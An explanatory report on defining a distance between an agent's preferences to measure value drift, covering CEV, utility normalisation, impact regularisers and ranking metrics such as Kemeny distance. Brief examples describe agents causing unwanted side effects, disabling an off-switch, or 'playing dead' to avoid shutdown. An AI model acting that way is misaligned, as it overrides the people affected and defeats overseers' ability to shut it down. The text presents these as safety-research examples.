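# Measuring how far an agent's preferences have moved from where they began

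## What preference distance is meant to measure

Preference distance is a number that measures how different two sets of preferences are. The two sets may belong to two agents, but more often they belong to one agent at two times, such as a person before and after an education or a language model before and after retraining. A person's actual preferences can also be compared with a model of what that person would want after much more thought. Value drift is a change in an agent's values over time, whether or not the agent would welcome it, and the agent's starting values are the preferences it had before the change. Measuring the size of a drift would make it possible to set a threshold, a distance beyond which the change counts as unacceptable or at least triggers a check.

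### Fred and the two boxes

An early attempt to describe values in terms of distance comes from AI safety. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity if its builders could make it do anything they chose. His answer, roughly, was that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act where those wishes agree.

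Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred picks and "volition" for the sense in which he wanted box B all along.

To get from Fred's decision to his volition, a helper has to extrapolate, which means imagining a Fred who knows where the diamond is and asking what that Fred would choose. The imagined Fred is an extrapolated agent, a real or modelled version of an agent as it would be after more knowledge, thought or self-improvement. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that produces one a "dynamic", and warns that the label guarantees nothing, because someone could also apply it to a process that replaces Fred with a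 potted plant and infers his wishes from the plant.

In the box example, the step is too small to notice. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. This Fred would need years of schooling, answers to moral questions he can't yet ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible Freds would reach different answers after those years, and it isn't clear that today's Fred would recognise any of them.

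Yudkowsky describes such an extrapolation with three quantities. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to your present self, and also how firm the steps were that led to it. Distance comes in four grades, and his own examples fit them fairly well.

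| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | The actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | The present self would readily agree after an explanation | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | The present self would need long education and argument, after which the result looks obvious | Fred, who hates Steve, would give up his plan to kill him |
| Long | The present self finds the result incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous | Remote future selves prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow |

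Yudkowsky says at the start that the quantities are "ad hoc" and that something more elegant will probably replace them. He gives no formulas or units for them.

The definition of distance combines how hard something is to explain, which depends on the listener, with how firm the steps were, which depends on the evidence. These can vary independently. A long proof in number theory is firm at every step but impossible to explain to most people, while a guess about how Fred would feel towards his brother after one good conversation takes a sentence to explain and may rest on almost no evidence.

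Neither of them is a difference between two rankings. Present Fred ranks box A above box B, and informed Fred ranks B above A. This is the largest possible change in a strict ranking of two options, yet it counts as a short distance. Or suppose that centuries of thought changed only Fred's preference between two kinds of cheesecake, for reasons today's Fred could not understand. The distance is then long, even though the ranking has hardly changed.

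The Steve case raises the same problem. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to stop him hurting people, but his actual motive is hatred, and if he had less of it he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky grades this as a medium distance, but adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would probably regard the same extrapolation as short. Fred's values before and after are identical in both versions, and only the familiarity of the step differs.

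### Distance as a discount on authority

Yudkowsky mostly uses distance to decide how much influence an extrapolated self should have. He imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. That is a poor reason to push people today into filling their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Distance should therefore weaken instructions to do something much faster than instructions not to, and he says the same of spread.

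Yudkowsky argues that ruling out a narrow slice of possible futures takes little influence because it leaves nearly everything else open. Such a prohibition can therefore rest on weaker agreement and more remote selves than a command that steers everyone into a narrow slice. The argument depends on the prohibition being narrow, since a ban on most of what people might do would restrict the future as much as a command. Yudkowsky therefore requires more consensus for a veto the wider the slice it would remove.

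One could write the rule as two weights that both fall as distance grows, with the weight on positive instructions falling faster than the weight on warnings. Yudkowsky doesn't do this, and he suggests no rates. Either way, there is no single cut-off, since a future self can be too distant to give instructions but still close enough to give a warning.

The paper does set cut-offs elsewhere. A person helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, which is the edge of short distance. This limit exists because people extrapolate badly and have evolved to like running other people's lives. A young AI should also stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down when there is too much "chaos", to which spread and muddle contribute. Yudkowsky doesn't mention distance there.

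Later in the same paper he also demotes the influence rules to "auxiliary dynamics", optional features of a pleasant future that might not belong in the initial design because they could make it too hard to move far from the programmers' first attempt. He still uses distance in his answers to questions at the end, where he imagines asking what definition of wisdom your wiser self would choose, then what the still wiser self would choose, while keeping track of the growing distance from the start. His later account, in the entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the explanatory wiki Arbital, sorts extrapolation by its direction (more knowledge, more arguments considered, more self-knowledge and self-control) and doesn't measure how far it goes.

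### Preferences, utilities and metrics

To define a literal distance between preferences, this report treats a preference as an agent's ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that theorists commonly place on such a ranking. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A. When both hold over a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the ranking by assigning higher numbers to the options the agent prefers.

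Suppose you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in that order represent your ranking. To learn how far apart the cities are for you, somebody could offer you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you would as soon take the lottery as the trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 describes you just as well. Each number on the second scale is four times the number on the first, plus one:

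u′ = 4u + 1

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are free choices. Arbital's *Utility function* explains, with flavours of ice cream, that changing them preserves the relative size of the intervals. On both scales, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

Preference distance therefore can't be computed by subtracting one utility function from the other, which is the most obvious method. Subtracting the first scale from the second gives gaps of 1, 3.25 and 4 for the cities. These add up to a distance of 8.25, even though both scales represent the same person's unchanged preferences. The encyclopedia entry uses "distance" for utilities, but it means how far apart two options are for a single agent. Preference distance has to compare one whole ranking with another.

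Some other terms describe what an agent does with its preferences, or what its designers put in their place. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. It can change while the preferences stay put, as Fred's does when he sees inside the boxes. A reward function is the numerical score that a reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns by trial and error, learns to accumulate over time. Regret, in the technical sense, is how much worse an outcome is, by a given set of values, than the best that was attainable. On the 0-to-1 scale above, ending up in Bangkok when Cardiff was available is a regret of 1/4, and ending up in Amsterdam is a regret of 1. If no flights go to Cardiff, Bangkok carries no regret at all. So regret depends on the options as well as on whose values do the scoring. (Yudkowsky uses the word in its everyday sense, for looking back and wishing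 you had chosen otherwise.)

In mathematics, a distance in the strict sense is a metric. It is the same from P to Q as from Q to P, it is zero only between identical things, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose the distance between Fred's values at twenty and at forty is 2, and the distance between his values at forty and at sixty is 3. The distance from twenty to sixty can then be at most 5, so a measure that gave 7 would not be a metric. The distance could be as little as 1 if his values drifted back after forty.

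A pseudometric relaxes the second condition, so two different things can be at distance zero. This suits utility functions, since the two holiday scales are different functions but should be at distance zero.

Fred's three ages also show why the point of comparison matters. With a fixed reference, we compare every later version with the original, here Fred at twenty. With a moving reference, we compare each version only with the one just before it, and the sum of those steps gives only an upper bound on the total distance from the original.

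Yudkowsky's distance is not a metric, and he never claimed it was. It isn't symmetric, because the present Fred may need years of teaching to understand the later Fred, who may simply remember what he used to think. The triangle inequality doesn't apply either, because it requires adding distances, and ordered labels like "short" and "medium" can't be added.

### Changes of belief and changes of value

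Fred's switch from box A to box B also raises the question of whether his preferences changed at all. Suppose he thinks box A has a 90% chance of holding the diamond, and he values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0. Box A then has an expected utility of 0.9 and box B has 0.1. After he looks inside box A and finds it empty, the expected utilities are 0 and 1. His ranking of the boxes has reversed, but his ranking of outcomes (diamond over no diamond) has not changed. A preference distance would therefore be at its maximum if computed over boxes and zero if computed over outcomes.

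The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of models of preference change. In one kind, preferences change because beliefs do. For example, somebody who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste. In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 version, the agent's evaluation of fully specified possible worlds stays fixed, and new information changes only their probabilities. In the other kind, the evaluation itself changes, as when somebody tires of mustard A and comes to like mustard C better. If the old order was A, B, C, the new one might be C, A, B, where only C has moved, or C, B, A, where A and B have also switched places. Knowing only that C now ranks above A isn't enough to tell which.

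The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart from outside because both show up as different choices. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, which all look like changes of taste, could come from stable preferences under new prices and incomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such models can cover every case, and some cases do seem hard to explain this way. Fred now hates Steve less, so he is horrified that he once wanted to kill him, and he need not have learned anything new about Steve. Most worries about value drift concern changes like Fred's, so a measure that can't separate them from ordinary learning will raise a false alarm whenever an agent learns something.

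### Definition, measurement and threshold

Preference distance is not of much use unless someone can define it, measure it, and justify a threshold on it, and all three remain open questions.

A definition of preference distance needs a starting point and an end point, and for an extrapolated agent the end point may not exist. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that Yudkowsky's criterion requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. The starting point is also uncertain. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people hold preferences in layers, over different time horizons, and form them partly through interaction. It is then unclear which layer counts as the starting values.

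A less ambitious measurement doesn't require settling any of this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) defines drift as the difference, in percentage points, between how often a fine-tuned model's responses count as aligned and how often those of a control do, where the control's fine-tuning contained nothing harmful. For a model whose answers vary little, the test can detect a drift of about 3 points. But two models could each fall by 3 points and have come to favour quite different things.

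We can't determine how much drift is too much from the smallest drift an instrument can detect. An agent might cross any threshold through a series of changes that are each well below it, or with the full approval of its earlier self. Anyone who defends a threshold has to explain why it should matter in those cases.

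## Why preferences are harder to compare than states of the world

### Distances between states

AI safety researchers already have working distances between states of the world, which they built to stop reinforcement-learning agents from causing damage nobody asked for. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path if its reward function doesn't mention vases, and no designer can list everything that shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtracted a general penalty from the reward at every step:

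reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d is a distance from some baseline state of the world, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. There is no threshold. An agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

The choice of baseline matters a lot. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent irreversible changes that it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues settled on comparing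 each action with doing nothing at that moment. This baseline works much like a moving reference, whereas the starting state is fixed.

Their distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states, and R(x; s) is the chance of getting from x to s if the agent tries. Suppose a room's state depends only on whether each of two vases is whole, which gives four states. While both vases are whole, all four states are reachable. Breaking one vase makes two states permanently unreachable, a distance of 2/4, and breaking both makes three unreachable, a distance of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives a distance of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

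Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalised any change in how well it could do on each:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect under the i-th extra function. The penalty applies to gains in Qᵢ as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better at nearly everything. Turner and colleagues drew the extra functions at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds.

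The size of the Q values is arbitrary, so the penalty is divided by the total the agent could attain by doing nothing. This gives the penalty's weight, λ, a definite meaning. Finishing the task ends the episode and leaves nothing more to attain, so the rescaled penalty is exactly 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

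Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed such penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and found them promising for some side effects, but with important problems unsolved. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by testing instead, for instance with emulated tools that reveal risky actions without causing harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), on reversibility classes for agents' actions, and *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, both still cite relative reachability.

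As the world changes, relative reachability holds the list of states constant, and attainable utility holds the set of extra reward functions constant. When preferences change, the evaluations themselves change. "Doing nothing" is also a weak baseline, since Fred's values would probably have drifted between the ages of twenty and forty whatever he did.

### Utilities have no natural unit

The unit of a utility scale is a free choice, as with the two holiday scales, so we can't compare the strength of two people's preferences from their utilities alone. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of whether the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. Comparing Fred at twenty with Fred at forty raises the same problem. Even an agent's own record of its values can mislead. *Corrigibility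 with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that may rewrite its reward function into an equivalent one, and subtracting the old function from the new one would wrongly show drift.

The usual remedy is to normalise both utility functions, putting them on a standard scale before comparing them. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Another method subtracts the average utility and divides by the standard deviation, so that every agent's utilities have a variance of 1.

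These two can disagree about which of two agents has changed more. Suppose Fred at twenty rates five jobs, and we compare him with two men he might become by forty.

| Job | Fred at 20, range 0–1 | Fred A | Fred B | Fred at 20, unit variance | Fred A | Fred B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Clerk | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Baker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
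| Teacher | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Sum of gaps from Fred at 20 | | 0.75 | 1.00 | | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Fred A is closer to his younger self on the 0-to-1 scale, but Fred B is closer with unit variance. Squaring the gaps before adding them gives the same reversal. Fred B's opinion of all three middle jobs fell, and subtracting his lower average cancels part of that drop. Fred A's opinion rose for one job and fell for two, so subtracting his average cancels less. Only Fred A reversed any of the original order, and how much that should count depends on how we measure distance between rankings.

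A third scale, one of several in the forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, sets the best outcome to 1 and the average to 0. On this scale, Fred B is again closer (1.14 against 1.52). But getting this result on two of three scales isn't evidence that Fred B is closer, because we could keep inventing scales.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods* for normalising utility functions by their variance, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives every person or moral theory an "equal say". That is a good property for a vote, but it has no obvious bearing on drift, where nobody is sharing power between Fred at twenty and Fred at forty. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with the same three philosophers, concedes that their search for a principled way to normalise each utility function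 separately failed "in a certain sense".

Variance also depends on how someone draws up the list of options. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that earlier work on variance voting hadn't settled what to take the variance over when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. It also gives a case where the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option shouldn't change how the others compare. In the table, splitting "pilot" into "airline pilot" and "cargo pilot" would change every average and variance, even if Fred's views stayed the same.

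The 0-to-1 scale can show a change where there was none if the two records cover different options. Suppose Fred's preferences haven't changed, but at forty he rates only clerk, baker and pilot. Clerk is now the worst option he rates, so it becomes 0, and baker moves from 0.50 to 0.25. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for votes in which people score only some of the alternatives. Roughly, normalising each voter's scores separately and then counting the votes one alternative at a time can produce the wrong outcome even when nobody disagrees. The paper solves this by scaling the voters jointly, using the options they have in common.

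A threshold set on one scale doesn't hold on another either. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents preferences as weights on d features of an outcome, and uses two scales, one where the weights add up to 1 and one where their squares do. The preferences are the same on both scales, but an error of at most ε on one guarantees only an error of at most ε√d on the other, which is ten times larger with 100 features.

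### The same behaviour fits many preferences

Even with an agreed scale, we have to work out Fred's utilities, usually from what he does. If he smokes at twenty but not at forty, he may have come to care more about his health, or he may have cared just as much all along and gained self-control.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns R into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy. Even with perfect knowledge of the policy, which the paper assumes, the observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy.

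Behaviour alone puts no upper or lower limit on how far an agent's preferences have moved. Any two policies, one from before and one from after, can be explained by the same reward function with different planners, which makes the distance zero. They can also be explained by opposite reward functions, R and −R. This is true even if the behaviour hasn't changed, because a planner p pursuing R acts exactly like a planner −p that pursues −R but gets everything backwards.

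The natural reply is that these readings are silly and we should choose the simplest one. Most of the paper is an argument that this doesn't work. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and considers three absurd accounts of a person:

- He wants nothing, and his planner just outputs what he does.
- He gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and he takes it.
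- He gets −1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and he always picks the worst option.

Each of these accounts adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so none is much longer than the shortest possible account. The sensible account needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for things, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is about two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

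These results aren't equally firm. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is complicated, and they support this with qualitative arguments, such as the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about the reversed pair doesn't need this conjecture, and it is the more worrying argument for measuring drift.

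A better reply is that people attribute preferences to each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs can't come from observation alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them plus enough data will settle the rest. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose rationally, and much of machine learning assumes rationality plus random noise. Both assumptions fail when people make systematic mistakes. Asking Fred what he wants adds evidence, but people's reports of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order.

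When measuring drift, we can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in values if we assume that the planner stayed the same. That assumption seems fine for a person over a week, but it is much less plausible for an extrapolated agent, which is supposed to be better at thinking.

### When the agent's concepts change

So far, the earlier and later agents have ranked the same things, but an agent that learns new concepts may rank outcomes its earlier self couldn't have described. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent built on classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum model, which may contain no atoms as such, its utility function no longer refers to anything. The paper calls this an ontological crisis,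 where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

De Blanc proposes translating utilities from the old model to the new one. If U assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and a map φ takes each state of the new model to states of the old one, then U applied after φ assigns utilities to the new states. The map may be uncertain, sending one new state to two old ones with probability ½ each. To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible, both about the results of actions and about what the agent will see.

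He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs mapped the ends to the ends and the new middle position to the two old middle ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal is to stand at the new right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

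This goal was an easy case because it concerned an end of the corridor. If the agent had valued the old second position at 1 and the old third at 0, the new middle position would be worth about 0.5, a value the agent had never given to anything. The search also uses only predictive fit, so it doesn't account for which distinctions the agent cared about. De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc" and says it isn't feasible for large models.

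Preference distance measures drift relative to a translation of the old goal, so anyone who sets a threshold on it has to defend the translation as well. Suppose that after the discovery the agent gives the right-hand end of the corridor a utility of 1 and everywhere else 0. The gaps between these utilities and those of the translated goal sum to 0. De Blanc mentions another reading, which he finds less plausible, on which the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. If the old goal is translated that way, the gaps sum to 2, even though the agent and its behaviour are the same.

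### Distances between whole decision problems

One way to avoid translating by hand is to let the distance find the matching. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, wanted to know whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still do so in a similar one. They used an existing distance between Markov decision processes, which are decision problems made up of states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards. It starts with two states, one from each problem:

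d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions of [c_R × |r₁ − r₂| + c_T × W(next₁, next₂)]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, W measures how far probability must move, under the distance d, to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The definition is therefore recursive, and two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The distance between two whole problems is the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart in the other problem. This distance is a pseudometric.

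Gunter and colleagues use this distance to prove a theorem about shutdown. If every policy within ε of the best possible value in one problem shuts down within N steps on average, then every policy within ε/2 of the best in any sufficiently close problem shuts down within N + 1. The theorem requires that no other state be too close to the shutdown states. Without this condition, one could replace shutdown with a state where the agent "plays dead", staying put for a long time and then leaving with some tiny probability. No nearly optimal policy in the new problem would ever shut down, even though the distance between the two problems can be arbitrarily small.

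The theorem's cut-off rests on a proof that behaviour below it stays safe. But the proof covers only shutdown, and Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted distance may be too small to be useful. The distance also mixes the agent's rewards with its surroundings, so an agent will register as having moved if its world works differently, even if its values are unchanged.

The problem of scale remains. Suppose an agent can repeatedly press a left button for a reward of 1 or a right button for 0, and a second agent gets 10 and 0 for the same buttons. The agents have identical preferences, but with both weights at ½, the distance between their problems satisfies d = ½ × 9 + ½ × d, so it is 9. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their distance does not match systems that differ only in the scale of their rewards.

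They suggest multiplying one set of rewards by h and the other by 1 − h, and choosing the h between 0 and 1 that brings the two problems closest together. In the button example, h = 10/11 reduces the distance to 0. They add that this method may fail if the best h is 0 or 1, since one reward function is then closer to no reward at all than to the other. This can happen when two agents want opposite things. If the second agent gets −10 for the left button, the distance shrinks steadily as h approaches 1, where the second agent's rewards become 0 and the first agent is compared with one that doesn't care about anything.

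## Distances between rankings

We can avoid the problem of utility scales by comparing only the order in which an agent ranks things, ignoring how strongly it prefers one to another. An order has no zero point or unit, so it doesn't need normalising. But this loses information, because Fred ranks teacher above baker whether he prefers teaching slightly or strongly. Economists and statisticians have studied distances between rankings since at least the 1930s, often to measure how far apart voters' rankings are or to find the ranking that best represents them all.

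### The Kemeny distance

The best-known distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. It is usually named after the mathematician John Kemeny, who in 1959 gave a set of conditions that only this distance meets.

If an agent ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst and its ranking changes to b, a, c, d, only the pair of a and b has reversed, so the distance is 1. The distance is also 1 if the ranking changes to a, b, d, c instead, because only c and d have reversed. Four options make six pairs, so a complete reversal gives the maximum distance of 6.

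A pair that one ranking ties and the other orders counts as half a reversal. Kenneth Bogart extended the distance in 1973 to agents that can't compare some options at all, and gaining or losing a comparison also counts as half. Some papers double all these figures. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, use the formula

δ(R, R′) = |R \ R′| + |R′ \ R|

Here R is the set of pairs (x, y) for which the agent finds x at least as good as y, and the formula counts the pairs that appear in one set but not the other. Swapping a and b removes (a, b) and adds (b, a), giving a distance of 2, while a new tie adds one pair, giving a distance of 1. The figures below are half these distances, so that a swap counts as 1.

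By the Kemeny distance on the five jobs, Fred B is closer to his younger self than Fred A is. Fred A moved clerk above baker and teacher, a distance of 2. Fred B reversed no pairs but came to rate miner, clerk and baker equally, which makes three ties and a distance of 1.5. Fred B was also closer with unit variance, but not on the 0-to-1 scale. Fred A would be closer if a tie counted as a full reversal instead of half.

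Kemeny's five conditions fix that value and everything else about the distance:

- Metric: the distance is a metric in the strict sense, and therefore symmetric.
- Betweenness: if a ranking lies between two others, its distances to them add up to exactly the distance between them. It lies between them if it agrees with both wherever they agree, and elsewhere sides with one of them or calls a tie.
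- Neutrality: relabelling the options changes nothing.
- Reducibility: if both rankings have the same options in the same order at the top or the bottom, removing those options changes nothing.
- Normalisation: the smallest distance above zero is 1, which only sets the unit. (With ties allowed, this gives the doubled figures.)

The proof appeared in Kemeny's 1962 book with J. Laurie Snell. Can and Storcken found that one of its five conditions, reducibility, follows from the other four. They show that each of those four is necessary by giving functions that fail only that one. For example, a distance that is 1 whenever two rankings differ fails only betweenness, and one that counts every disagreement involving option a twice fails only neutrality.

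Three options are enough to see why the position of a swap can't matter under these conditions. There are two direct ways to turn a, b, c into c, b, a by swapping neighbours:

- abc → bac → bca → cba, which swaps the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair
- abc → acb → cab → cba, which swaps the bottom pair, then the top pair, then the bottom pair

By neutrality, every swap at the top adds the same distance, t, and every swap at the bottom adds the same distance, s. Betweenness requires both routes from a three-item ranking to its reverse to have the same total distance, so 2t + s = 2s + t, which gives t = s. The same argument applies to any three neighbouring positions in a longer ranking. A distance that gives more weight to the top of a ranking must therefore violate betweenness, neutrality or symmetry.

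Betweenness is an attractive property for measuring drift. If Fred's ranking changes a little each year and no pair ever changes back, his yearly Kemeny distances add up to the distance between his first and last rankings, so a running total with a moving reference equals the distance from a fixed one. Neutrality is harder to accept. It makes sense in an election, where a measure shouldn't favour any candidate, but it also means that coming to prefer lying to honesty counts as no larger a change than coming to prefer tea to coffee.

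### Comparing what the agent would choose

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, object that the Kemeny distance does not account for how preferences are used, which in economics is mainly to make choices. Their example is the 2020 American presidential election. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about how to rank the two minor candidates cast the same vote, while two people who disagree only about how to rank Trump and Biden cast opposite votes. The Kemeny distance is the same for both pairs.

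Their alternative looks at every menu, meaning every set of two or more options that the agent might have to choose from. In the four-option example, swapping a and b changes the best choice in four menus: {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}. Swapping c and d changes it only in {c, d}, because a or b wins in every larger menu. The distance, which they call the top-difference semimetric, adds up the differences over all menus S:

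D(R, R′) = Σ |M(S, R) △ M(S, R′)|

M(S, R) is the set of best options in the menu, where an option is best if the agent strictly prefers no other option in the menu to it. The symbol △ denotes the set of options that are in one set but not the other. When the best choice changes from a to b, both options are in this set, so the menu adds 2 to the distance.

| New ranking, from a, b, c, d | Kemeny distance | Menus with a new best choice | Top-difference |
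|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| a, c, b, d | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a, b, d, c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c, d, b | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| d, c, b, a | 6 | 11 | 22 |

The Kemeny distance and the top-difference can order two changes differently by size. Moving b from second place to last produces twice the Kemeny distance that swapping the top two does, but a smaller top-difference.

Twenty options make over a million menus, so Nishimura and Ok also give a shortcut for rankings without ties. For each option x, let kₓ be the number of options that both rankings put below it. With n options,

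D = 2(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^(kₓ + 1)

When a and b swap, kₓ is 2 for both of them, 1 for c and 0 for d. This gives 30 − (8 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 8, as in the table. For Fred's jobs, the top-difference is 12 for Fred A and 5 for Fred B, a much wider gap than between their Kemeny distances. Fred B's new ties are all at the bottom of the ranking, where they affect few menus.

An agent that loses its preferences altogether is another hard case for the Kemeny distance. If it can no longer compare any of the four options, it has lost six comparisons, which count ½ each, so the distance is 3. Reversing the bottom three options to get a, d, c, b also gives a distance of 3. The top-difference is 17 for the lost preferences and 8 for the reversal, because when the agent can't compare anything, every option in every menu becomes an acceptable choice.

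### The axioms behind the top-difference

Nishimura and Ok prove that only the top-difference satisfies four axioms, which they build from small changes that add or remove one comparison. The first axiom, additivity, is a restricted form of betweenness that requires distances to add up along a series of these changes only if each change brings the agent's choices closer to those of the final ranking. In particular, the agent may stop ranking something above b only if it already ranks above b everything that the final ranking does. Otherwise b could briefly become a best choice in menus where it is not best under either the initial or the final ranking.

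This restriction allows changes near the top of a ranking to count for more. On the route from abc through bac and bca to cba, the top-differences of the steps are 4, 2 and 4, for a total of 10, while the direct distance is 8. In the menu of all three options, the best choice goes from a to b and then to c, so the route counts two changes where the direct comparison counts one. A running total that measures each step from the previous ranking would therefore overstate the drift, even though no pair of options ever changed back.

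The second axiom sets the unit of distance, using an agent that ranks everything else above a and b and can't compare those two. If the agent comes to prefer a to b, the change affects only the menu {a, b} and counts as 1, whatever a and b are. By the third axiom, adding or removing any other comparison counts as 1 for each menu it affects. Swapping a and b in the running example removes one comparison and adds another, and each change affects four menus, so the total is 8. The fourth axiom puts two preferences at distance zero if they contain the same strict comparisons. Without the second axiom, the other three allow a family of measures in which some options carry more weight than others.

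Because of the fourth axiom, the top-difference is zero between an agent that is indifferent between all its options and one that can't compare any of them. It is therefore a pseudometric in the sense used so far, which economists here call a semimetric, although it is a proper metric for agents that can compare all their options. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, use the top-difference to find the complete preference closest to an incomplete one, and suggest that the distance between the two could measure how indecisive the agent is. But total indifference is a complete preference, and it is at distance zero from an agent that can't compare any of its options, so the most indecisive agent possible would get an indecisiveness score of zero.

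The measure also gives every menu equal weight, including menus the agent will never see. An agent that will only choose between c and d has changed completely if it swaps them, but this swap has the smallest top-difference in the table. If we knew how often each menu would come up, we could weight the menus accordingly, but the result would measure the agent's circumstances as well as its preferences.

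### Weighting disagreements by position

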